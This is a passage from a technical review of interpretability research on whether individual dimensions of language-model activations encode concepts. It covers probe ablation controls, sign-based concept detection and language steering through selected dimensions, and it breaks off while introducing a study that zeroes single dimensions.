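Zeroing a single dimension is the case where $\hat w$ points along that dimension. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that we can infer whether the model needs the concept from a large drop in performance, or from no large drop, only if a newly trained probe fails on $h'$.

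In his two-dimensional example, a model stores a binary value $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses dimension 1. Ablating that dimension changes the vector to $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one recovers $y$ perfectly from dimension 2. If the model uses dimension 1, its performance collapses even though $y$ is still available. If it uses dimension 2, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use $y$.

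Jiang tested this on small transformers, Mamba models and recurrent networks that tracked a running state, such as the parity of a string of bits or the depth of nested brackets. A probe refitted after the ablation recovered its original accuracy in every case he checked. In the first layer of the bracket-counting transformer, the probe's accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation, although the ablation reduced the model's task performance by close to a third.

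A stronger test removes one probe direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing the subspace spanned by these directions reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to normal, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. In one of these models, removing a single probe direction had reduced accuracy on the parity task by only 0.02%. That direction accounted for no more variance than a random one, so removing it had barely changed the vector.

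These are small models and artificial tasks, and the method removes only what a linear probe can read. Jiang's objection also doesn't affect every conclusion. If zeroing dimension 1 destroys performance, the model does depend on dimension 1, though it may also have stored the concept elsewhere.

### Controls for a claim about single dimensions

To show that a few dimensions are responsible for an effect, a study should compare them with random dimensions whose values the intervention changes by a similar amount, not just with an equal number of random dimensions. If the chosen dimensions are outliers with no comparable dimensions, the study can instead use random directions scaled to the same change in length. Jiang used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's.

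A rotation control repeats the entire analysis along random axes, including the selection of the best ones. Products such as $w_i\delta_i$ are uneven even without special structure. If the entries of $w$ and $\delta$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the terms larger than $t$ in absolute value hold a share

$$t\,K_1(t)$$

of the total absolute score, where $K_1$ is a modified Bessel function. The share is one half at $t \approx 1.26$, and about 15% of the terms are larger than that, or roughly 620 of 4,096. For the absolute entries of a single random direction, the corresponding figure is 24%. Real weights and activations are not Gaussian, so a rotation of the actual vectors gives a better baseline. It should be run with and without the outlier dimensions, which could make the standard basis look special on their own.

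Dimensions need to be evaluated on different prompts from the ones used to select them. Among 4,096 scores of pure noise, the largest is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-ranked dimensions will look impressive on the selection prompts. A learned mask can overfit in the same way, because it has thousands of adjustable entries and is often fitted to only a few hundred prompts.

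The selected dimensions should also be changed together, because scoring each one separately would have missed both the cancellation between dimensions 1 and 2 in the example and the collapse of the Llama models. Patching only the selected set tests whether it is enough to produce the effect, and patching all the other dimensions tests whether the effect can occur without it. To check for effects the ranking missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any remaining effects. To claim that a set of dimensions holds all of a concept, a researcher must also train a new probe after ablating the set jointly and confirm that the probe fails.

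## Reading concepts from individual dimensions

A probe on a single dimension can do little more than compare that dimension's value with a threshold. If this comparison is enough to detect a concept, the concept is readable from the dimension, whether or not the model uses it there. Researchers have found single dimensions that work well for some tasks and groups of dimensions that work well for many tasks. It is less clear whether randomly rotated axes would work just as well.

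### Selecting dimensions for a probe

An ordinary linear probe reads all dimensions at once, so its accuracy doesn't show how many of them it needs. Training a separate probe on every subset of dimensions is infeasible, because a vector of 768 dimensions has about $10^{231}$ subsets. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) avoids this with a Gaussian probe. The probe fits a Gaussian to the word vectors for each value of a grammatical property, such as singular or plural. Restricting a Gaussian to a few dimensions only requires deleting the other entries of its mean and the matching rows and columns of its covariance. A single fit therefore provides a probe for every subset, and a search can add dimensions one at a time.

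They applied this method in 36 languages to BERT and to fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. FastText needed fewer dimensions than BERT to capture most of the information about a property. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) used a different probe on multilingual BERT and found that some combinations of language and property need more dimensions than others.

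Later work on sparse probes moved to MLP neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only a few of these neurons. They saw no reason to expect sparsity in the residual stream, because it has no nonlinearity that would favour particular axes.

### One dimension after fine-tuning

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) reported in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* that one dimension can hold nearly everything a fine-tuned model needs for a task. They fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They took the dimension with the highest variance across sentences, searched for the threshold that best separated the two answers on training data, and tested that threshold on validation data.

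| Model | Average accuracy of full model (%) | Average accuracy with one dimension (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Pythia 410M | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| Pythia 70M | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 |

The single dimension almost matches the full model in GPT-2 but not in BERT. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, using only this dimension lowers BERT's accuracy from 90.1% to 69.7%. Guessing gives about 50%, so this drop, which Rudman and colleagues describe as a 23% decrease, removes about half of BERT's advantage over chance. BERT's dimension with the fifth-highest variance does much better, coming within 0.6% of the full model on the same task.

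Fine-tuning may explain why single dimensions classify so accurately. If it pushes the sentence vectors into two tight clusters, one for each answer, then any axis that isn't nearly perpendicular to the line between the clusters will separate them, including many random axes. The dimensions that contribute most to the distance between the clusters will also have high variance, which would explain the strong correlation Rudman and colleagues found between a dimension's variance and its accuracy.

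Another of their results does suggest that the standard basis matters. For every task, GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have put the new information into dimensions that were already outliers. But the threshold test shows only that an observer can read the answer from one dimension. Rudman and colleagues also say that the value in that dimension drives the model's decisions, but they would have to change the value and observe the output to show this.

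### Reading concepts from signs

A more recent method, Bag of Dims, keeps only the sign of each dimension's value. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Signs Were Always There* that these signs are enough to identify tens of thousands of concepts.

They first run the model on every token in its vocabulary separately, with only a start-of-text marker before it, and record the sign of each dimension. For a concept such as "animal", they choose 50 tokens by hand. Let $p_d^+$ be the fraction of these tokens for which dimension $d$ is positive, and $p_d^-$ the same fraction for the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is

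$$\text{Score}_d = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_d^+ - p_d^- \rvert$$

A score of 0.5 means that the sign is useless for detecting the concept, and 1 means that it is always right. If a dimension is positive for 90% of animal tokens and 40% of others, its score is 0.75, the minimum for inclusion in the "animal" feature. To test a new token, one counts how many of the included dimensions have the sign expected for animals:

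$$a(t) = \frac{\text{number of included dimensions with the expected sign}}{\text{number of included dimensions}}$$

Every dimension has one vote, and the procedure involves no training. Nalagatla and colleagues tested it on 175 concepts (171 for Mistral, because of its smaller vocabulary), including emotions, numbers, professions and parts of computer code. The table gives results at three-quarters of each model's depth. AUC is the probability that a token belonging to the concept gets a higher score than one that does not.

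| Model | Dimensions | Average score of the best dimension | Chance level for the best dimension | AUC with all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 0.877 | 0.631 | 0.999 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2,560 | 0.874 | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5,120 | 0.871 | 0.648 | 0.999 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.998 |

The chance level is the score that the best dimension exceeds for only 5% of random sets of 50 tokens. It is well above 0.5 because the best of thousands of dimensions will score well by luck. If every sign were an independent coin flip, at least one of 2,560 dimensions would reach 0.65 for about 6% of random token sets, which is close to the reported values. The real concepts clearly score above the chance level.

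A score of 0.87 requires a difference of 0.74 between the two fractions, so at least 74% of the other tokens must have the opposite sign. The best dimension for a concept therefore has one sign on most of the vocabulary and the opposite sign on most of the concept's tokens.

Results depend on whether the text begins with a start-of-text marker. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of the work, left out the marker and reported lower average scores, between 0.77 and 0.84. In Gemma's middle layers, fewer than 40% of the concepts had a dimension scoring above 0.75. Without the marker, each token comes first in its text, where massive activations usually occur and the vector is almost the same for any token. This may have made the concepts harder to detect.

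### Finding concepts without labels

The method can also search for concepts without hand-picked tokens. It takes one token, finds the 60 others whose signs match its own in the most dimensions, and sorts these neighbours into groups by the dimensions on which they disagree. The neighbours of "France", for example, separate into words for its capital and the names of other countries. Before searching, the method subtracts each dimension's average over the vocabulary, because dimensions that are positive for almost every token would otherwise dominate the comparison.

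Across the four models, the search found between 81,006 and 682,323 concepts in the residual stream, with a typical concept using 44 to 181 dimensions. These totals depend on a threshold for merging similar groups, and Nalagatla and colleagues do not claim that they are the true number of concepts. The groups detect their own held-out members with an AUC of at least 0.998. This is weak evidence of their quality, because the search selected all the members, including the held-out ones, for having similar signs.

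Comparisons with a trained SAE are more informative. For Gemma 3 4B, Nalagatla and colleagues used an SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection. On held-out tokens from 153 concepts, sign voting had an average AUC of 0.990, compared with 0.971 for the best single SAE feature. The sign features used a median of 41 dimensions.

They also compared the two methods on whole documents from four datasets, with tasks such as identifying a news topic or a language. They built a dictionary of 16,000 sign patterns from the unembedding matrix and trained classifiers that could use only $k$ entries from it. They did the same with the SAE's 16,384 features.

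| Number of features $k$ | Accuracy with SAE features | Accuracy with sign patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

The SAE is better when the classifier can use only a few features, but the difference disappears at 50. A test of removing concepts gave a similar result. When the researchers removed one or two features, only the SAE impaired the intended classifier measurably more than other classifiers. When they removed 50, the sign patterns were more selective than the SAE.

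The comparison suggests that one can often avoid training an SAE. It doesn't show that individual dimensions are special, because each sign pattern combines many of them, and an equally large dictionary of sign patterns in a rotated basis might work as well.

### Signs preserve most of a vector in any basis

Two vectors that point in similar directions will usually have similar signs, whichever axes one uses. Take two vectors at an angle $\theta$ and choose a random axis. The vectors have opposite signs along it only if the plane perpendicular to the axis passes between them. This happens with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the expected share of axes on which they agree is

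$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Axes with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 59.7% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 66.7% |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 79.5% |

With 2,560 axes, the share on which two unrelated vectors have the same sign varies by about one percentage point around 50%. Two vectors with a modest cosine similarity of 0.3 have matching signs on almost 60% of axes, which is ten standard deviations above chance. Counting matching signs is therefore a good way to find similar vectors in any basis, and models tend to give related words similar vectors.

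A vector also stays close to its original direction when one replaces each entry with its sign. For a vector $x$ with Gaussian entries, the cosine similarity between $x$ and its signs is

$$\frac{\sum_i |x_i|}{\sqrt{d}\,\lVert x\rVert} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

Outliers reduce this value, to 0.71 in the earlier example with 1,279 Gaussian entries and one entry of 20. A random rotation would spread the outlier over all the axes and return the value to about 0.80, so signs may preserve a real residual-stream vector better after rotation than in the standard basis.

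This explains one of the main results in favour of Bag of Dims. Nalagatla and colleagues replaced each entry of the final vector with its sign before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. The full model's top-ranked token stayed in the top five for 56% to 94% of prompts, depending on the model, but ranked first for only 37% to 65%. When they shuffled the signs among the dimensions, the top-five figure fell to zero.

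We should expect all of this in any basis. Suppose the unembedding vector of the predicted token has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the final vector. With signs alone, the similarity falls to about $0.80 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, plus a random error of about $0.6/\sqrt{2560} = 0.012$. The token still stands out from unrelated ones, although another token with a similar score may overtake it. Shuffling the signs produces a vector unrelated to the original, so it would destroy the prediction in a rotated basis too.

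Keeping only the signs of the 800 largest entries usually improved the predictions further. For a Gaussian vector of width 2,560, this raises the cosine similarity with the original from 0.80 to 0.86, because it drops the smallest entries, which count too much when every sign has equal weight. At width 5,120, it should lower the similarity to 0.74, yet top-five accuracy in Qwen3 32B rose from 55.5% to 75.5%. The largest entries in this model probably hold more of the vector's length than in a Gaussian vector. That would be a real property of the standard basis, but it concerns the size of the entries, not the meaning of their signs.

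### Dimensions that seem independent

Nalagatla and colleagues also argue that dimensions carry almost no information about one another. They measured the mutual information between the signs of random pairs of dimensions, which is how much knowing one sign reduces uncertainty about the other. On running text, the average was between 0.0005 and 0.0011 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

Very weak correlations can add up over thousands of dimensions. If the values are Gaussian, 0.0009 bits corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.055. In a stream of 2,560 dimensions, correlations of this size are enough to reduce the variation to the equivalent of about 290 independent directions. Pairs of random axes in such a space would also be almost uncorrelated, so the measurement does not show that the standard basis separates information unusually well.

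The researchers then compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted dimensions, with a small neural network that could combine them in more complicated ways. On Qwen 3.5 4B, both had an average AUC above 0.99, and the network did no better. This shows that the concepts are linearly readable. The researchers also conclude that reading dimensions one at a time loses nothing of practical value. But the comparison gives little evidence about which axes are best for reading the concepts, because logistic regression already reads a direction that mixes all the dimensions and would find the same direction in a rotated basis.

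### The missing rotation control

The most direct test would be to rotate the recorded vectors randomly and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best dimensions. Neither version of the work reports this test. It would take little compute, because rotating stored vectors requires no new runs of the model. A fair test would subtract the vocabulary average first, because the rotation would otherwise spread the constant part of any outlier over every axis and could give almost all tokens the same sign.

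When Nalagatla and colleagues test models with random weights, the best dimension's average score falls to between 0.60 and 0.68, and the number of detectable concepts drops to 0 of 175 in two models and 11 in the third. The concepts must therefore come from training. However, training also brings the vectors of related words closer together, which would make their signs similar in any basis.

The best single dimension's score of 0.87 is the strongest evidence for the standard basis. Whether random axes could match it depends on how similar a concept's tokens are. Suppose that any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.3 after subtracting the vocabulary average. Their common component then shifts them by about $\sqrt{0.3} = 0.55$ standard deviations along a typical random axis. On the best of 2,560 axes, the shift is about 3.6 times larger, or 2.0 standard deviations. If zero falls between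 the concept's tokens and the others on this axis, the score is about 0.86. A score of 0.87 may therefore be unremarkable for closely related words, but it would be surprising for loosely related ones.

Two other experiments from the same work suggest that the method does not need a special basis. One applies it to the value vectors inside attention heads, which the model computes by multiplying the normalized residual stream by a matrix that can mix all its dimensions. The best dimension's average score was about the same before and after this step.

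| Model | Residual stream | Value vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.883 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.854 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.871 | 0.864 |

Nalagatla and colleagues interpret this as evidence that attention preserves the structure of individual dimensions. The result could equally mean that concepts are readable along almost any set of axes. Value vectors have their own rotational symmetry, since the head's output matrix can undo a rotation applied to them. But Adam may favour certain axes there too, so the comparison can't replace a random-rotation test.

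The other experiment uses the toy networks from the research on superposition. Their architecture favours no particular axes in the hidden layer. Sign voting still recovered 88% to 100% of the stored features, as many as were recovered by reading each feature along its own direction. The researchers use this result to argue that features can be decoded from signs even under superposition. It also shows that features can be read from signs without lining up with individual dimensions.

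When de Varda and colleagues ran a rotation control, the correlations between models fell only slightly. If Bag of Dims behaves similarly, a rotation should make its scores slightly worse but preserve most of its ability to detect concepts.

### The reply to superposition

Superposition is usually an argument against reading dimensions individually, because features that outnumber the dimensions must overlap. Nalagatla and colleagues reply that overlapping is not a problem for sign patterns. In a pattern, each of $D$ dimensions can be positive, negative or absent, so there are

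$$3^D - 1$$

possible patterns, or about $10^{1221}$ for 2,560 dimensions. Two features can share dimensions and still differ in the rest.

This count does not account for interference between concepts that occur together. If "animal" requires a dimension to be positive and "number" requires it to be negative, a vector that represents both can satisfy only one of them. With many dimensions per concept, a few such mismatches may not matter, but the same is true of slight overlaps between directions in a high-dimensional space.

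The researchers don't claim to have refuted superposition. They call the dimensions "independent" because combining them in more complex ways did not improve detection, not because they are statistically independent. In the earlier version, Nalagatla also says the standard basis may not be the only or best one for reading features, and claims only that it is good enough in practice. The evidence supports this weaker claim much better than the claim that individual dimensions have a privileged role.

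### Flipping the signs

To test whether the model uses these patterns, Nalagatla and colleagues reversed the signs of a concept's dimensions while the model was running and measured the average change in the logits of the concept's tokens. Unlike zeroing, reversing signs leaves the divisor in RMSNorm unchanged.

They compared this with setting the same dimensions to their expected signs and with reversing an equal number of random dimensions. The table shows results averaged across animals, numbers, colours, food and countries.

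| Model | Reverse the concept's signs | Set them to the expected signs | Reverse random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −21.8 | +1.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | −11.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.3 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Reversing the concept's signs has by far the largest effect in every model. Nalagatla and colleagues also reversed the signs of a different concept's dimensions, excluding any the two concepts shared. This changed the target logits by only 0.02 to 3.5, so the effect is fairly specific to the concept.

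The other two controls are weaker than they look. The researchers present the middle column as proof that the sign matters, not the magnitude, because both interventions use the same dimensions and magnitudes. But most of these dimensions already have the expected sign, so setting it again barely changes the vector. The researchers give the same reason for why the intervention doesn't make the model produce the concept. The random control is weak because the dimensions in a feature tend to have larger values than the rest, so reversing them moves the vector further than reversing the same number of random dimensions.

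The effect appears only when they reverse more than about 200 to 500 dimensions, and reversing one dimension or a small group does nothing noticeable. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the group, not on any single dimension. In a stream of 2,560 dimensions, one would expect about the same threshold for a direction with no special alignment, since half of a random direction's squared length falls in its largest 318 entries. So even the causal evidence for Bag of Dims suggests that the signal is spread over many dimensions.

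In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, then restored only the original signs of its activations in an early layer, leaving the magnitudes corrupted. This recovered most of the lost probability of the correct answer, and often nearly all of it. The signs seem to be sufficient here, but restoring them also restores much of the original vector. Two Gaussian vectors with the same signs and unrelated magnitudes have a cosine similarity of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, whichever basis the signs are taken in.

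### Producing a concept

Setting the expected signs does not produce a concept, so Nalagatla and colleagues built a separate target to produce one. They summed the unembedding vectors of the concept's tokens and kept the sign of each entry. They then found the inputs to each attention block's output matrix whose weights best matched these signs, and pushed the top 150 to 300 in the required direction across a range of middle layers. A language model judged the resulting text to be fluent and about the concept in 60% to 77% of trials.

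They argue that a model reads and writes a concept through different dimensions, because the rank correlation between a dimension's reading strength and its "write-target polarity" is only 0.01 to 0.11. If polarity means the sign of the target, this correlation would be close to zero even if the model used the same dimensions for both, since reading strength is never negative and there is no reason for strong dimensions to have mostly positive targets. The dimensions they rank highest for writing are better evidence, because their average reading scores were only 0.55 to 0.61.

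### A probe with 107 dimensions

In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026), a probe needed only 107 of a vector's 5,376 dimensions, and none of the 107 dominated. The model is a 27-billion-parameter transformer that Aviss modified to carry information from each token's vectors to the next token. It can also run several times on the same token before producing an output. The probe uses the vector at the first generated token to predict whether additional runs would preserve or spoil the model's eventual answer.

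A probe can work well on 107 dimensions, 2% of the stream, even if the signal is spread across every dimension of the stream. Suppose that each dimension contains the same weak signal, with the averages for the two outcomes 0.25 standard deviations apart and independent noise. One dimension would have an AUC of only 0.57, but the sum of any 107 would separate the outcomes by $0.25\sqrt{107} \approx 2.6$ standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.97. The probe's success therefore does not show that the information is stored in 107 special dimensions. To show that a particular set is special, one would have to test a new probe on the remaining dimensions and measure how many axes a probe needs after a random rotation.

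### Readable information and use

Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a model may encode information without using it applies to all these probes. The sign-reversal experiment answers it only for certain layers. In Qwen3 32B, the concepts are almost equally detectable at layers 48 and 60 of 64, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90, but reversing the signs reduces the concept's logits at layer 60 and has no effect at layer 48.

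Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that later layers repair the damage by recovering the concept from the rest of the context. If so, the model might still use the pattern at layer 48 when nothing disturbs it. It also might not use the pattern there at all. Their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but one could test for this repair by holding the outputs of the later layers fixed.

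### Meanings that change with the dataset

Another objection is that the label researchers give a dimension may depend on the dataset they used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit can seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. A researcher who looks only at the sentences where the unit's value is highest may mistake a pattern in the dataset for the unit's meaning. The same illusion arises for directions that combine several units, so choosing a different basis does not avoid it.

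Bag of Dims builds its features from isolated tokens and then tests them in running text. The features still detect their concepts, with average AUCs between 0.82 and 0.96. They also respond to context. In 69% to 83% of cases, a word with two meanings, such as "seal", scored higher in the sentence where its meaning matched the feature's concept. Failures were common when both meanings were concrete and closely related. For instance, "copper" scored higher on the metal concept in the sentence where it did not mean the metal.

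These results support assigning a meaning to the whole group of dimensions, but the meaning of a single dimension is much less stable. In running text, about 42% of dimensions have a different sign than they had for the isolated token, although these are mostly dimensions with small values outside the feature. The sign also depends on which average one subtracts first. In Gemma, 48.5% of dimensions have a different sign when one subtracts the average over isolated tokens instead of the average over ordinary text.

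Each dimension also belongs to a great many concepts. The search in Gemma's residual stream found 422,645 concepts, with a median of 44 dimensions each. If every concept used 44, the average dimension would belong to more than 7,000 concepts. Knowing that a dimension is positive would make thousands of concepts slightly more likely without identifying any of them. In the earlier version of the work, the dimensions that made up a feature in one layer overlapped with those in a distant layer no more than chance would predict. Even a correct label for a dimension may therefore apply only to the layer where the label was found to hold.

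## Changing a model's output through a few dimensions

In the Bag of Dims sign-reversal experiments, the output changed only when hundreds of dimensions were reversed. Other studies have overwritten, zeroed or shifted smaller sets, sometimes a single dimension. Such an intervention can make the model worse at everything, which shows only that the model needs those dimensions to function. An intervention is more informative if it changes the output in one chosen respect, such as its language, and leaves the rest the same.

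### Finding the dimensions for a language

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) gives the clearest example of a specific change. Overwriting a few hundred dimensions at one layer makes models answer in a different language. The study starts from the observation that models trained mostly on English seem to form an answer in English before translating it. Researchers see this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's vector. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the logit lens produces English words with the right meaning from layer 22, even when the final answer is in another language. Between layer 22 and the last layer, a small number of dimensions change a great deal while most change little. The researchers suspected that these few dimensions turn the answer into the target language.

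To find them for French, for example, the researchers run the model on 50 French sentences and average the vectors over tokens and sentences. They do this at a middle layer $\ell$ and at the last layer $L$, and give each dimension $i$ the score

$$\delta_i = \left|\mu_{L,i}^{\text{French}} - \mu_{\ell,i}^{\text{French}}\right|$$

They keep the $K = 400$ dimensions with the highest scores, which is 7.8% of the width of Llama 2 13B and 9.8% of the width of the other models they tested. With English translations of the sentences, they can instead compare the French and English averages at the last layer. Neither version requires training, and using more than 50 sentences did not improve the results.

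They then give the model an English text and overwrite the selected dimensions at a single layer $j$:

$$h'_{j,i} = \begin{cases}\alpha\,\mu_{L,i}^{\text{French}} & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is selected}\\ h_{j,i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Values grow with depth, so later layers need a larger $\alpha$.

### Switching language and keeping the meaning

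The researchers prompt the model to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without naming the language. A classifier checks whether the output is in the intended language. For the outputs that pass, the researchers compute BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They multiply the success rate by BLEU to get a combined score.

They compared their method with two that change MLP neurons. Kojima and colleagues replace the activations of neurons that predict the language well, and Tang and colleagues switch on or off neurons that are active mainly in a few languages. The table shows averages over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

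| Model | Method | Correct language | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MLP neurons (Kojima) | 60.8% | 12.5 | 7.56 |
| | MLP neurons (Tang) | 72.3% | 21.8 | 15.80 |
| | Dimensions, French text only | 91.1% | 18.3 | 16.63 |
| | Dimensions, with translations | 92.6% | 17.9 | 16.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | MLP neurons (Kojima) | 47.4% | 12.2 | 5.80 |
| | MLP neurons (Tang) | 63.7% | 22.4 | 14.23 |
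| | Dimensions, French text only | 96.9% | 16.7 | 16.14 |
| | Dimensions, with translations | 96.3% | 18.1 | 17.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dimensions, French text only | 93.9% | 20.7 | 19.47 |
| | Dimensions, with translations | 76.8% | 10.0 | 7.70 |
| Aya 23 8B | Dimensions, French text only | 55.6% | 16.5 | 9.34 |
| | Dimensions, with translations | 61.7% | 17.3 | 10.69 |

("French text only" stands for text in whichever language is the target.)

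In the two Llama 2 models, overwriting dimensions switches the language much more reliably than the neuron methods do. Its translations get somewhat lower BLEU scores than those from Tang's method, but BLEU covers only successful outputs, so the two methods are not scored on the same sentences. Their BERTScores, which compare meanings instead of exact words, are almost the same (0.929 and 0.935 on the 7B model). Overwriting is less reliable in Aya 23, where it produced Chinese only 22.8% of the time.

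The comparison is less clear because the researchers searched for the best layer and strength for their own method but ran the neuron methods with published settings. They also give no BLEU score for the same models when the prompt simply names the language, so we cannot tell how much the intervention lowers translation quality.

Question answering gives a rougher estimate of how much steering degrades the answers. The researchers asked questions in English and steered the answers into German, Spanish or Chinese. On Llama 2 13B, the overlap with the correct answers (an F1 score out of 100) was 26 to 27 with their method, 22.7 with Tang's, and 68.2 for English answers without steering. Some of the drop from 68.2 is unavoidable, because the steered model has to translate an answer it could otherwise copy from the text. The intervention clearly changes the output language, but the evidence that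 it changes little else is weaker.

### Why the same dimensions recur across layers

The researchers obtained nearly the same dimensions whichever later layer they compared with the last one, and they take this as evidence that fixed dimensions control the transition to the target language. The same pattern would also appear if some dimensions had very large averages at the last layer, because every comparison includes those averages and they would determine the ranking. Suppose one dimension averages 1 at layer 22, 3 at layer 30 and 12 at the last layer, while another averages 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5. The first changes by 11 from layer 22 to the last layer and by 9 from layer 30, while the second changes by 1 and 0.7, so both comparisons select the first dimension.

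The interventions are better evidence. In most of the middle and later layers tested, overwriting the same dimensions at a suitable strength produced the target language more than 60% of the time. This fits how the residual stream works, since a value written at layer 19 stays in its dimension unless a later block cancels it.

The selection rule also assumes that the middle layers contain little information about language. Martins and Dunn (2026) found in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* that this assumption fails for Llama 3.2 1B. They took sentences with the same content in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged the vectors for each language, and checked which average each sentence was closest to. At least 98% of sentences were closest to their own language's average in the first, middle and last layers. A middle layer can thus predict English words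 while still containing information about the input language. The change from a middle layer to the last one is not a pure measure of language, because it includes everything else that changes between those layers.

Many of the selected dimensions are shared between languages. In Llama 2 7B, Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400 dimensions, and French and Spanish share 152. Two random sets of 400 would share about 39. Even French and Japanese, the least similar pair, share 88. Some of this overlap may come from dimensions that grow toward the last layer in any language.

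Comparing French with English at the last layer avoids this problem, since growth common to both languages cancels. At $K = 50$, 77.6% of the dimensions this comparison selects are also selected by the first rule, so the dimensions that change most tend to differ between languages. But both rules use absolute differences, which favour dimensions with large values. A dimension that averages 60 in English and 62 in French would rank above one that averages 0.1 and 0.9, even if the second separated the languages perfectly. The selected set may therefore include many outlier dimensions. Since those often favour common words, overwriting them with their French averages might work partly by making common French words more likely. Measuring their direct contributions to the logits of common French and English words could test this.

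### Language dimensions in speech models

A score that accounts for the spread of values avoids the bias toward large dimensions. Chi, Aldeneh and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models*, ranked dimensions by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two languages' means divided by the typical standard deviation within a language:

$$d_i = \frac{|\mu_i^A-\mu_i^B|}{\sqrt{\big((\sigma_i^A)^2+(\sigma_i^B)^2\big)/2}}$$

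One study used speech encoders, models that turn audio into vectors, to detect recordings in which a speaker switches languages. In the encoder of Whisper-small, 8 of 768 dimensions gave an F1 score of 0.798, compared with 0.786 for a classifier that read all 768. The same dimensions recurred across language pairs, and one ranked in the top 1% for 55.2% of the 105 pairs. If dimensions had been picked at random for each pair, the most frequent one would have appeared in about 5.3% of pairs.

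That baseline is too easy to beat, because the 105 pairs come from only 15 languages. A dimension that separates seven languages from the other eight could rank highly for $7 \times 8 = 56$ pairs, or 53%. Some randomly rotated axes would probably rank highly for many pairs for the same reason, but Chi and colleagues did not test any. They also measured the dimensions without changing them, so their results do not show that the model uses them.

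*Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings* (Liang, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) concludes that language information is "scattered across many dimensions" of two multilingual models, but its results are compatible with a small set of language dimensions. The paper's "dimensions" are learned directions, each of which can mix all 768 entries of the vector. Capturing the differences among roughly 100 languages took about 100 of these directions. For a single pair of languages, one of the paper's two methods needs only one direction, which doesn't determine how many of that direction's entries are large.

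### How much a few hundred dimensions would hold by chance

Even if language were stored along a direction unrelated to the standard basis, the largest 400 of that direction's 4,096 entries would hold about 43% of its squared length, by the Gaussian calculation for random directions. Steering through 400 dimensions could therefore work for many directions if the intervention is strong enough.

The results for smaller sets are more impressive. On Llama 2 7B, the combined score was 15.80 with 400 dimensions, 14.91 with 100 and 13.62 with 50. Fifty dimensions are only 1.2% of the width, but they achieved 86% of the 400-dimension score. In a random direction, the 50 largest coordinates would hold only about 10% of the squared length. This suggests concentration in the standard basis, but it is not conclusive because the intervention writes in a scaled average of the whole activation, which may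 move a dimension much further than the difference between languages would.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* reports no comparison with random dimensions, matched either in number or in the size of the change, and none with a rotated basis. The paper's dimensions would easily outperform random ones, since overwriting random dimensions would erase content and add little information about language. A more informative test would be whether the best 50 axes of a rotated basis switch the language equally well.

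Measurements of other behaviours also need to be compared with a random direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, found that 51 to 54% of dimensions held 95% of the squared norm of a direction associated with refusal. The expected figure for a random direction is 55%, so this result alone is not evidence of sparsity.

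### Zeroing one dimension at every layer

Single dimensions have the largest effects when researchers remove them throughout the model. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set each dimension in turn to zero at every layer, except in the initial embedding. For each dimension, they measured accuracy on 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

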